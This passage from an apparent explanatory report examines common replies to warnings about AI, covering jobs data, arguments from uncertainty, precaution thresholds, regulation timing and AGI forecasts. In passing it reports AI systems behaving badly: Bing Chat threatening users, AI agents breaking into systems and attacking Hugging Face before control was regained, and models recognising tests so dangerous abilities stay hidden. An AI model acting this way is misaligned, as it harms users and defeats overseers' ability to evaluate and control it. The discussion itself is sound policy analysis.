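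The case for lasting human work is stronger where customers care who does it. The economist Alex Imas calls such work the relational sector, and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. In *What will be scarce?*, he cites Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with fewer staff and more machines, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. In an experiment he ran with a colleague, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human artist's print by 44 per cent, but raised the value of a print made with AI by only 21 per cent.

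Imas's main argument is that people change what they buy as they get richer. They can eat only so much, so when food becomes cheap, they spend the money they save on other things. If AI makes goods cheap, he expects people to spend more on the attention of other people. He accepts that labour's share of income may still fall, and he is less hopeful about poorer countries that depend on making goods for rich ones.

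People say they want a human involved. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than a person at reading medical scans. Only 3 per cent would rely on the AI alone, while 81 per cent wanted both and 14 per cent wanted only a human. But the question didn't mention a price, and a doctor who only checks the AI's reading can get through many more scans in a day.

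Trammell doubts that such preferences will keep labour's share of income high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he notes that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of the American economy, and that wages in the sector come to less than 0.6 per cent. People's time is also limited, and an evening at a concert can't be spent on whatever machines offer. If that is good enough, people may turn down human company even when it is free, much as few travellers would choose a slow and bumpy horse.

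Even if he is wrong about that, a preference for people protects the number of jobs better than it protects pay. Somebody who insists on a human carer will pay more than 10 cents for a visit, but how much more depends on how many people are offering visits. If AI has taken over report writing, many former report writers will be offering them too.

### "Others may lose their jobs, but not me"

Many workers accept that AI will destroy jobs but expect to keep their own. Three American surveys from 2026, by Quinnipiac University, Pew Research Center (2026) and Gallup, give an idea of how many. Saad (2026) published the Gallup results on 15 September in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*.

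| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | 70% think AI is likely to reduce the number of job opportunities for people | 56% in April 2025 |
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | 800 employed adults | 30% are very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their own jobs obsolete | 21% in April 2025 |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | 71% think AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years | 64% in 2024 |
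| Saad for Gallup, September | Workers | 27% worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete | 20% a year before |

Gallup's question is about technology in general, and only Pew's specifies a period. The results are still close, and all show growing worry. Quinnipiac's margin of error is 3.3 points for all adults and 4.3 for the employed, so the gap between 70 and 30 per cent is too large to be sampling error. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, commented that people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it.

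Workers can, without contradiction, expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and expect to keep their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would nine out of ten workers who expected to keep theirs. Employers can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave, as banks have done with tellers. A 60-year-old can reasonably expect fewer jobs in 20 years and not worry about her own. Quinnipiac's larger group also includes retired people, who have no job to lose.

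Some workers may well be overconfident, but a pollster would have to ask for numbers to show it. If the average worker thought one job in five would disappear within ten years but put the risk to their own job at one in fifty, retirements alone would hardly explain the difference.

"My job is safe" doesn't answer a warning about jobs in general, even when it is true. Losing one job in ten would mean losing about 16 million jobs in the United States, nearly twice as many as the country lost in the recession that began in 2007. People in safe occupations would feel the effects too, though not always for the worse. Displaced workers might compete for their jobs, but a richer economy might also need more of what they do. The most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has the economy 32 per cent larger by 2030. In that scenario, wages in occupations based on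 thinking, such as accounting, are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster, so a plumber would be right to feel safe.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed evidence comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who use records from ADP, which runs the payroll for millions of American workers. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then track employment in each age group, comparing workers within the same firms. Their first paper, in August 2025, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, puts employment of young workers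 in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers.

A 19 per cent gap doesn't mean that 19 per cent of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in exposed occupations fell from 100 to 90 while employment elsewhere grew from 100 to 111, the gap would be 19 per cent even though only one in ten exposed jobs had gone. Those who missed out on an exposed job may also have found other work, which would appear in the comparison partly as growth elsewhere.

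AI may not be the only cause either. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and an American tax change that year made it more expensive to employ software developers. The gap also began to open when ChatGPT had only just appeared and few firms were using it, so AI can hardly explain the earliest part. Comparing workers within the same firm helps to rule out causes that affect the whole company equally, but firms short of money may have cut junior office jobs first, which would look much the same in the data. However, explanations based on the events of 2022 become less convincing if the gap is still growing four years later.

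For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Neither had changed measurably for workers who used chatbots. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks by themselves. An average across workers who already have jobs would also miss most of the harm to people who were never hired.

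The two studies are therefore compatible, and they fit the polls quite well. Up to the summer of 2026, most Americans who already had a job were right to think that AI would not take it, and people looking for their first job had the most reason to worry. Quinnipiac found that 81 per cent of the youngest adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, a higher share than in any other age group. If employers are hiring fewer juniors because AI can do junior work, how long older colleagues stay safe depends on when AI can do their work too, which payroll records can't predict.

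## "Nobody knows what will happen"

Nobody knows when AI will be able to do the work of experienced staff, or whether people will keep control of systems far more capable than today's. People who answer a warning by saying that nobody knows what will happen are therefore right, but they draw different conclusions from this. Some conclude that things will be fine. Others conclude that no estimate of the danger should guide policy, or that governments should wait for better evidence. There are serious arguments for ignoring the estimates and for waiting, but uncertainty alone is not a reason to expect a good outcome.

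### "We can't know, so it will be fine"

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen published an essay on AI and radical uncertainty, which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a period without radical technological change, and that period is ending whatever anyone does.
2. Nobody can predict the long-run effects of such a change, or even the medium-term ones. Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring.
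3. Every specific scenario is therefore unlikely, including the ones in which AI destroys us, and the right response to people who predict disaster is "radical agnosticism".
4. Since things can't stay as they are, we should ask whether we will get something in return for the upheaval. AI offers immense benefits, and America leads in it.
5. So we should "take the plunge".

Cowen adds that destruction is much easier to describe than a future in which everything still works, so people who keep arguing about AI tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

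Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to infer that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. People would have no idea what it was going to do, and that would not reassure them.

Alexander admits that he has trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, but he considers three possible readings. The first is that hardly anything threatens to kill all of humanity, so we should start from a very low estimate and move from it only for a strong argument. Alexander answers that this reopens the dispute about which past cases to count. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures. But then anyone could lower the estimated risk by thinking up more harmless futures. The third is that we should treat a risk as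 zero until somebody proves it exists. Alexander compares this to doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

Even if every future on the list were equally likely, counting them would not support Cowen's argument. A person can doubt every detailed story of disaster and still think disaster quite likely. Suppose the list has a hundred futures, and people lose control of AI in twenty of them, each by a different route. Each route has only a 1 per cent chance, but together they add up to a 20 per cent chance of losing control.

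Alexander is only partly fair to Cowen. "Therefore, it'll be fine" is Alexander's own phrase, which he puts between two quotations from the essay. Cowen expects a great deal of harmful disruption, though he thinks the good will considerably outweigh the bad, and he has funded research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend. Alexander also doesn't discuss step 4, on which most of Cowen's conclusion depends. If we face radical uncertainty whether or not we build AI, then uncertainty is no reason to hold back, and we can decide based on the benefits. But Cowen also writes that the risk is on a par with every other distant possibility and "simply should not impress you very much". Alexander is right to criticize him there for taking comfort from ignorance.

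Step 4 works only if the danger is about equally great whether or not we build advanced AI. A world that did not build it would still have wars and epidemics, but no superintelligent machine to lose control of. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of AI, Cowen can't either, yet he expects the benefits to exceed the harms, fears that waiting would produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and rules out international cooperation.

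A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* adds that engineers can tell in advance that a certain design of nuclear power station might melt down, even though it may be hard to predict what a technology will do to society. Russell's argument about loss of control is partly this kind of prediction, because it is about how a machine with a given objective would behave. It is less certain than a judgement about a reactor, because engineers know how reactors work and nobody has yet built the machine he describes.

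Cowen has a better argument, summarised in his post *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). He says that people who expect AI to destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce a risk that is far from certain. This is a claim about what a government must be able to show before it restricts people, and it doesn't show that the risk is small.

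### "We can't know, so no number should guide policy"

Narayanan and Kapoor develop that claim in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government which limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a probability is not a justification by itself. If the two of them announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask to see the evidence. They know of only three ways to support such a number:

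- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI resembles nothing in the record closely enough.
- **Theory.** Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them work out how rare the large ones are. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and government.
- **Judgement.** A forecaster can ask people to trust a guess because earlier guesses turned out well.

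Most published estimates of the risk from AI are based on judgement, and they vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Some were AI experts, and others were "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well at predicting events such as elections and wars. The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

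| Group | Lower quarter of estimates ends at | Median | Upper quarter begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Nearly 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. The tournament also took place before the release of GPT-4, so the same people might give different answers now.

We can't use past success to decide which group to believe, because nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Someone with a good record on ordinary events could also habitually exaggerate rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same except that she never goes below 1 per cent. Their forecasts differ only on very unlikely events, and then by less than one percentage point. With a standard scoring method, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to tell confidently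 which forecaster is better. Yet the second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk of disaster ten-thousandfold. *Existential risk assessment*, a paper by specialists, accepts that methods for estimating such risks trade off rigour against accessibility, and says the field could easily improve on both.

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She mainly argues that people who refuse to give a number are still estimating. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how much the risk would increase, and what the range is. These are fair questions, because a government that decides to do nothing is acting as if the risk were below some level, even if it calls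 the risk "negligible" without stating that level.

She also defends forecasts of one-off events with the example of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade before 2023. The figure was 45 per cent on 28 January and 70 per cent on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Commentators in those weeks were still writing that Russia probably or definitely would not attack. The forecasters' success does little to support estimates of the chance of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in international politics, where there are many earlier conflicts to compare and troop movements to watch.

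A mistake in another of Hickman's examples supports her case better. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at about one in a million. This person thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. But 1 per cent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so their original estimate should have been at least ten times higher. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had said only that the risk was "negligible" and that a cyberattack would be "worrying".

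In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander answers the complaint that giving a probability implies more knowledge than anyone has. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of heads, and so does a coin you know is biased if you don't know which way. The probability expresses how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

Alexander goes too far when he adds that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 per cent. That person would also have to give 50 per cent to AI making everyone rich for ever and 50 per cent to it changing very little, although at most one of the three can happen. As he says, nobody is that ignorant. His own estimates are still rough. He gave 33 per cent for extinction from AI in his reply to Cowen, and 20 per cent for extinction before 2100 in the later essay.

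Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government can't justify a burdensome restriction just by saying that experts feel the risk is 3 per cent. But officials can decide without a precise estimate. They can work out how likely the disaster would have to be for a particular precaution to be worthwhile, then ask whether there is good reason to think the risk is higher or lower than that.

### How likely does the disaster have to be?

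Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a disaster that causes a loss of 500. It is worth taking if the probability of the disaster is above 1/500, or 0.2 per cent. If the precaution works only one time in ten, the expected benefit is a tenth as large, so the probability must be above 2 per cent. In general, if *C* is the cost, *L* the loss and *e* the chance that the precaution works, it is worth taking when the probability is greater than *C*/(*e* × *L*).

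The table shows the expected gain from the precaution, after subtracting its cost. The two middle rows are the median estimates from the tournament.

| Probability of disaster | Gain if the precaution always works | Gain if it works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.5 | −0.95 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | +0.9 | −0.81 |
| 3% (AI experts) | +14 | +0.5 |
| 10% | +49 | +4 |

The typical superforecaster and the typical AI expert differ by a factor of eight in their estimates of the risk, but both estimates justify buying the reliable precaution, and they lead to different decisions only about the unreliable one. When estimates run from 0.1 to 10 per cent, "nobody knows" is not a reason either to buy a precaution or to refuse it. Making a precaution ten times more reliable lowers the level of risk that justifies buying it as much as making it ten times cheaper, so research into which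 safeguards work may settle more disputes than another survey of probabilities.

Someone who can't choose between the estimates should use their average rather than the middle one, because the expected loss depends on the average. If 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent seem equally plausible, the middle estimate is 1 per cent, but the highest raises the average to 3.7 per cent. The unreliable precaution is therefore worth taking, even though two of the three estimates are below its threshold. A person who gave the 10 per cent estimate only one chance in twenty, and thought 0.1 per cent by far the most plausible, could reach an average below 1 per cent and reject the precaution.

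Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, objects to averages of this kind. He puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 per cent, but he prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3 per cent. That may better describe the world we are likely to live in, but it is a poor guide to choosing precautions, because people need them for the less likely world in which the risk is high.

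A precaution can also make things worse, and then it isn't justified however likely the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor believe this about restrictions on AI development, and Cowen similarly fears that with such restrictions America would lose its lead to China. Both are claims about how well a precaution works, and they need evidence as much as claims about the danger do.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

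If the loss in the example were 500 billion instead of 500, the threshold would fall from 0.2 per cent to one in 500 billion. It seems anyone who can describe a large enough loss can justify any precaution against it, however far-fetched the danger.

Some people count everyone who might ever be born among the victims of human extinction, which makes the loss almost unlimited and preventing it more important than any other aim. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God if there is even the smallest chance of an eternity in hell. In *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, a sceptic says that a billion-dollar political campaign for Pascal's original wager might at least be more honest.

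The objection is sound when the probability is so small that no evidence distinguishes it from zero. At one in 500 billion, it is just as easy to imagine that the precaution itself will cause the catastrophe, and the two fears cancel out. But a large potential loss doesn't by itself turn an argument into Pascal's wager. Homeowners reasonably insure against fire, although the chance of one in any given year is well under 1 per cent. If the risk of losing control of AI really were 1 per cent, its probability would be in the range that people ordinarily guard against, though the harm would be far greater.

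Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody has shown the risk to be 1 per cent, and they worry that such a figure would seem to justify stopping AI development altogether. The figure alone wouldn't justify that, since stopping would have enormous downsides and might not work. A cautious official could count only the people alive today, divide the estimate by ten and see whether a measure is still worthwhile. In the example above, an estimate of 3 per cent would become 0.3 per cent, which would still justify the reliable precaution but not the one that works one time in ten.

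### "We can't know yet, so wait for evidence"

Rinehart (2025) makes an economic case for patience in *The Value of Waiting*, published on the website of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. In finance, a "real option" is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. It has value because the firm may learn something in the meantime. Rinehart points out that governments have the same kind of option, since they can regulate now or wait until they understand the problem.

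Suppose a rule costs 10 to introduce, and the government can't recover this by repealing the rule later. There is an even chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule prevents harm worth 30. Introducing it today is worth 0.5 × 30 − 10, or 5. If the government waits a year and finds out for certain, it will spend the 10 only when the danger is real, so waiting is worth 0.5 × (30 − 10), or 10, which is twice as much.

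This assumes that an answer comes within the year and that the harm doesn't come first. Let *q* be the chance of an answer, and *h* the chance that a real danger strikes within the year. If no answer comes, the government introduces the rule at the end of the year anyway. Waiting is then worth 10(1 − *h*) − 5(1 − *q*).

| Chance of an answer within the year | Chance that a real danger strikes first | Value of waiting | Value of acting now |
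|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 100% | 60% | 4 | 5 |
| 20% | 0% | 6 | 5 |
| 20% | 30% | 3 | 5 |

With these numbers, waiting is better only if *q* is more than twice *h*. The argument also depends on the rule being hard to undo. If the government could repeal the rule without any loss, acting now would keep its options open just as well.

Rinehart adds that America already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, besides consumer protection, product recalls and court cases. These are a good reason not to rush out a new law for every faulty product. They are less useful against a loss of control, because most of them correct harm after somebody has suffered it. Rinehart says that detection is more important than prevention for existential risks, but a government can't detect much if the signs are in the private records of a few companies.

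*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that useful evidence will not automatically accumulate while governments wait. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's email could be used against them in court. A clean record can also make warnings easier to neglect, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before exploding on its tenth.

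The incidents of 2026 fit this account. Anthropic's records already contained evidence of its models' break-ins, but the company looked for such cases only after OpenAI's accident became public.

Casper and colleagues also describe a "deny and delay" playbook. In the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries called for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues ask readers to tell quotations from those disputes apart from quotations about AI, which is hard to do. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the United States Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 2024 members of Congress objected to a California AI bill, saying that current evidence did not justify the precaution.

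The resemblance proves less than it seems to. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking was harmful, and the Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that it caused lung cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that people will lose control of AI. Casper and colleagues also chose disputes in which the warning turned out to be right, just as people who list past panics choose warnings that turned out to be wrong. A demand for evidence can be worded the same way whether it is a delaying tactic or an honest request.

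Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research by over 100 experts, call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that are useless or harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is acute with AI because the systems change quickly while evidence about them arrives slowly, for several reasons:

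- **Tests are a poor guide to use.** In one study, models that researchers had trained to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about as well as the others on standard tests.
- **Models increasingly recognise tests.** A dangerous ability may therefore stay hidden until after release.
- **Outsiders can't repeat the work.** Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies keep much of what they know to themselves.

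Their own survey shows how quickly the evidence goes out of date. It covers research published before December 2025 and concludes that current systems lack the capabilities needed for a loss of control, which it defines as nobody having a clear way to regain control. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't refute that conclusion, because OpenAI regained control of its agents in July 2026. But an official who consulted the survey that month would have found nothing in it about the attack, the most relevant incident so far.

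Casper and colleagues propose a way to reduce the dilemma. They distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is an example of the first kind, and requiring nutritional information on labels is an example of the second. Regulators who know too little about an ingredient may have good reason to put off a ban, but they also have reason to require the information now. In the example, rules of the second kind raise *q*, the chance that waiting brings an answer.

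They list 15 measures, including a register of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, written shutdown procedures, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of serious incidents. When they compared six countries and the European Union in February 2025, only the EU had enacted a duty to report incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for governments to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for the leading developers.

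One objection is that the paperwork would burden companies. Casper and colleagues reply that it would burden them less than bans would, and that the largest developers have already promised to do much of it. They are too quick to call the cost of registration practically negligible, because companies may have to reveal valuable secrets and small firms may find compliance expensive. Another objection is that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers to pass them, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

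Reports don't stop a dangerous system by themselves, however, and preparing a response also takes time. A person who wants to wait for evidence should therefore be able to say in advance what finding would be enough and what should happen then. If they can't name any such finding, they aren't really waiting for evidence. Some safety commitments already include both a finding and a response, requiring the developer to add certain protections if a model shows a certain dangerous ability in tests.

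### Uncertainty about jobs

Economists disagree just as widely about employment, but governments can more easily act on uncertain forecasts about jobs, because they can reverse many of the measures and check the forecasts against monthly employment figures. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a lower standard of proof for preparing for economic disruption, since the stakes are lower and forecasters can build a record by predicting measurable changes.

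Some measures also cost little if the danger never appears. A government could offer wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a worse-paid one. If AI displaces few people, the government pays few claims. A law that forbids firms to automate an occupation is riskier, because it raises costs even if the workers didn't need protection, and those who benefit will resist its repeal. Training a generation for a single trade is also risky, because the students can't recover the years they spent if AI becomes able to do the work.

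Waiting also does harm, even if the economy eventually recovers. A graduate who spends three years without a first job may never catch up, even if the government then corrects its policy. Governments can shorten the delay by agreeing on a trigger beforehand. For example, they could extend unemployment benefit and subsidise the hiring of beginners as soon as youth employment in the most exposed occupations falls by a set amount, without first deciding which economists are right.

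## "It is too early to worry" and "it is too late to worry"

Some people say that nobody needs to act on warnings about AI yet, because dangerous systems are decades or centuries away. Others say that acting is pointless, because companies and governments will build those systems regardless. The two groups disagree about timing, but both advise against acting now. A person could move from the first view to the second as AI improves without ever thinking it was time to act.

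### Overpopulation on Mars and jets in 1925

Ng made his comparison with Mars in early 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview reproduced in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people there might be dying of pollution in a few hundred years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the line the following year, when Fortune (2016) reported that he didn't mind other people forming committees on the subject as long as he didn't have to join one.

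Ng thought it was too early to worry about control, but he told the interviewer that jobs were a bigger worry, because machines might displace workers in all kinds of fields much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers.

His evidence that human-level AI was far off came from machine translation. Programs had processed more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people, so he concluded that the field needed very different algorithms. It did need new ideas, but they came quickly. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and tested it first on translation. The computer scientist Cal Newport now argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations" away. He may be right,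 but nobody knows how many years those innovations would take.

Russell objects that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are already putting huge resources into building more capable AI. In a passage that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, he says a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat. His comparison is fair about the effort going into AI, but it makes the problem look better understood than it is, since everyone knows what air people need and nobody in 2015 knew what an advanced AI would be like.

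LeCun prefers to compare AI with aircraft. According to CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous*, he told the Financial Times in 2023 that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s, about 15 years before the first jet flew. In May 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes LeCun's reply on X that we first need some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He likened the researcher to someone in 1925 who urgently wanted to control aircraft that would carry hundreds of passengers over the oceans at nearly the speed of sound.

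*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes LeCun's reasoning at more length. He says engineers made cars and aircraft safe by repeatedly refining them, and will do the same with AI. He says mistakes along the way may hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity, and that there is little to discuss until somebody has a halfway credible design.

The point about designs is sound. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air because repeated pressure changes had weakened the metal of their cabins. No engineer in 1925 could have tested for this, because airliners did not yet have pressurised cabins. Some early work on AI safety has aged badly for a similar reason. Researchers imagined that programmers would write a system's goals into its code, but today's systems pick up their behaviour in training. Later researchers also have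 better tools and real systems to experiment on, so an hour of safety work may achieve more in ten years than it does now.

However, the history of aviation doesn't support waiting to regulate. By 1925 many countries had signed a 1919 convention that required airworthiness certificates for aircraft on international flights and licences for their pilots. Britain had employed an inspector of air accidents since 1915, and the United States passed its first aviation law in 1926. These rules did not cover jet engines, but when the Comets crashed, Britain had trained investigators, a research establishment and officials with the power to ground the aircraft. Work on a particular engine would probably have been wasted, but the inspectors were useful whatever engine came next. LeCun could accept this, since he complained to the Financial Times about regulating research and development, and the early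 rules mostly covered aircraft in use, but the AI incidents of 2026 happened during development.

LeCun's own forecast also makes his comparison out of date. According to *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of a July 2025 session, he said that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years. Jets began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1958. If those flights correspond to human-level AI, the field was at the equivalent of about 1950 when he spoke, and the Comet jet airliner had already flown by then.

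### Arrival date minus preparation time

Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that when to worry about a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. If AGI is 30 years away and preparation takes 20, work has to start within 10 years. If preparation takes 40, it should have started 10 years ago. Yampolskiy makes the same objection to people who say that superintelligence is centuries away, because making it safe might take even longer.

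Nobody knows how long the technical work will take, but there is some evidence about how long laws take. Bengio points out that legislation, regulatory bodies and treaties take many years, if not decades, while AGI's arrival date is unknown. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before the act became law in 2024. In July 2026 an amendment postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). That is about seven years from proposal to full effect, and a treaty between rival powers could take longer.

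Forecasts of the arrival date differ by decades. The table shows median dates from two organisations that collect predictions. The Metaculus dates come from the site's list of questions in July 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

| Who | What they were forecasting | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
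| About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | AGI | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | AGI | 2050 |

Much of the gap comes from definitions. Metaculus uses a list of tests, while the institute requires AI to beat 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert gave an 80 per cent chance. But definitions may not explain the whole gap. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

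*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, gives a relatively fast estimate, with METR's task-length measure doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If the measure was 16 hours in spring 2026 and kept doubling at that rate, it would reach 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, in late 2028. At the slower rate of 2019 to 2025, about seven months per doubling, it would get there in 2030. Trends can break, but even at the slower rate, reaching 2,000 hours would take less time than the EU took to bring its whole AI Act into effect.

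When the date is uncertain, the useful figure is the chance that AGI arrives before preparation is finished. Suppose preparation takes ten years and AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already. If the median wait is *m* years, the chance of arrival within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*). The first two rows of the table roughly match the later Metaculus date and the estimate from the institute's experts.

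| Median wait for AGI | Chance of being unprepared if work starts now | Chance if work starts in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 69% | 90% |
| 24 years | 25% | 44% |
| 100 years | 7% | 13% |

A constant yearly chance is a crude assumption, and many forecasters would put less weight on the next few years. Still, someone who expects to wait a century for AGI would nearly double the risk of being caught unprepared by delaying the work ten years. They can fairly argue that the work should be small and cheap, but it's hard to justify doing none.

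The top row shows why other people conclude that it is too late. Even if everyone started today, the work would probably be unfinished when AGI arrived. But people can change both numbers in the subtraction. Cutting the preparation time from ten years to five would lower the chance of being unprepared from 69 to 44 per cent. Delaying AGI so that it couldn't arrive for five years would have the same effect. Partial preparation may also help, as a partly built sea wall keeps out some storms.

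### "They will build it whatever anyone does"

Live Science headed an article about its readers' views "There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle", and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists it among its references. People who say this usually have an argument with three steps:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever anyone else does.
2. So nobody can prevent the harm it will do.
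3. There is no point in worrying about harm that nobody can prevent.

People who say it is too late to worry accept the worry about control, unlike people who give most other stock responses. They agree that a dangerous machine will be capable and that people may fail to correct it. If they are wrong about the timing, they have no other reason to be calm.

Even if somebody is certain to build advanced AI, it doesn't follow that it is too late to worry. Advanced AI could arrive in three years or thirty. The first developer could be a careful company, a reckless one or an army, and governments may or may not have inspectors and working shutdown procedures by then. The campaign group PauseAI wants to stop the development of the most powerful systems, yet its *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* calls powerful AI "inevitable at some point". These positions are consistent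 because the group is trying to change when powerful AI arrives and what safeguards are in place.

Nuclear weapons show that people can still influence how a technology spreads after it has been invented. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties, alliances, export controls and threats all helped to limit their spread.

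The third step fails for a different reason, which is that people can prepare for dangers they can't prevent. They build shelters against hurricanes and leave the coast when one is coming. The step is more reasonable if "worry" means the feeling. Someone with no influence over AI gains nothing by being anxious about it, and it would be unkind to tell them otherwise. But this is advice about how to live with a danger, and it doesn't excuse a minister or the head of an AI company for doing nothing.

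### Why developers race

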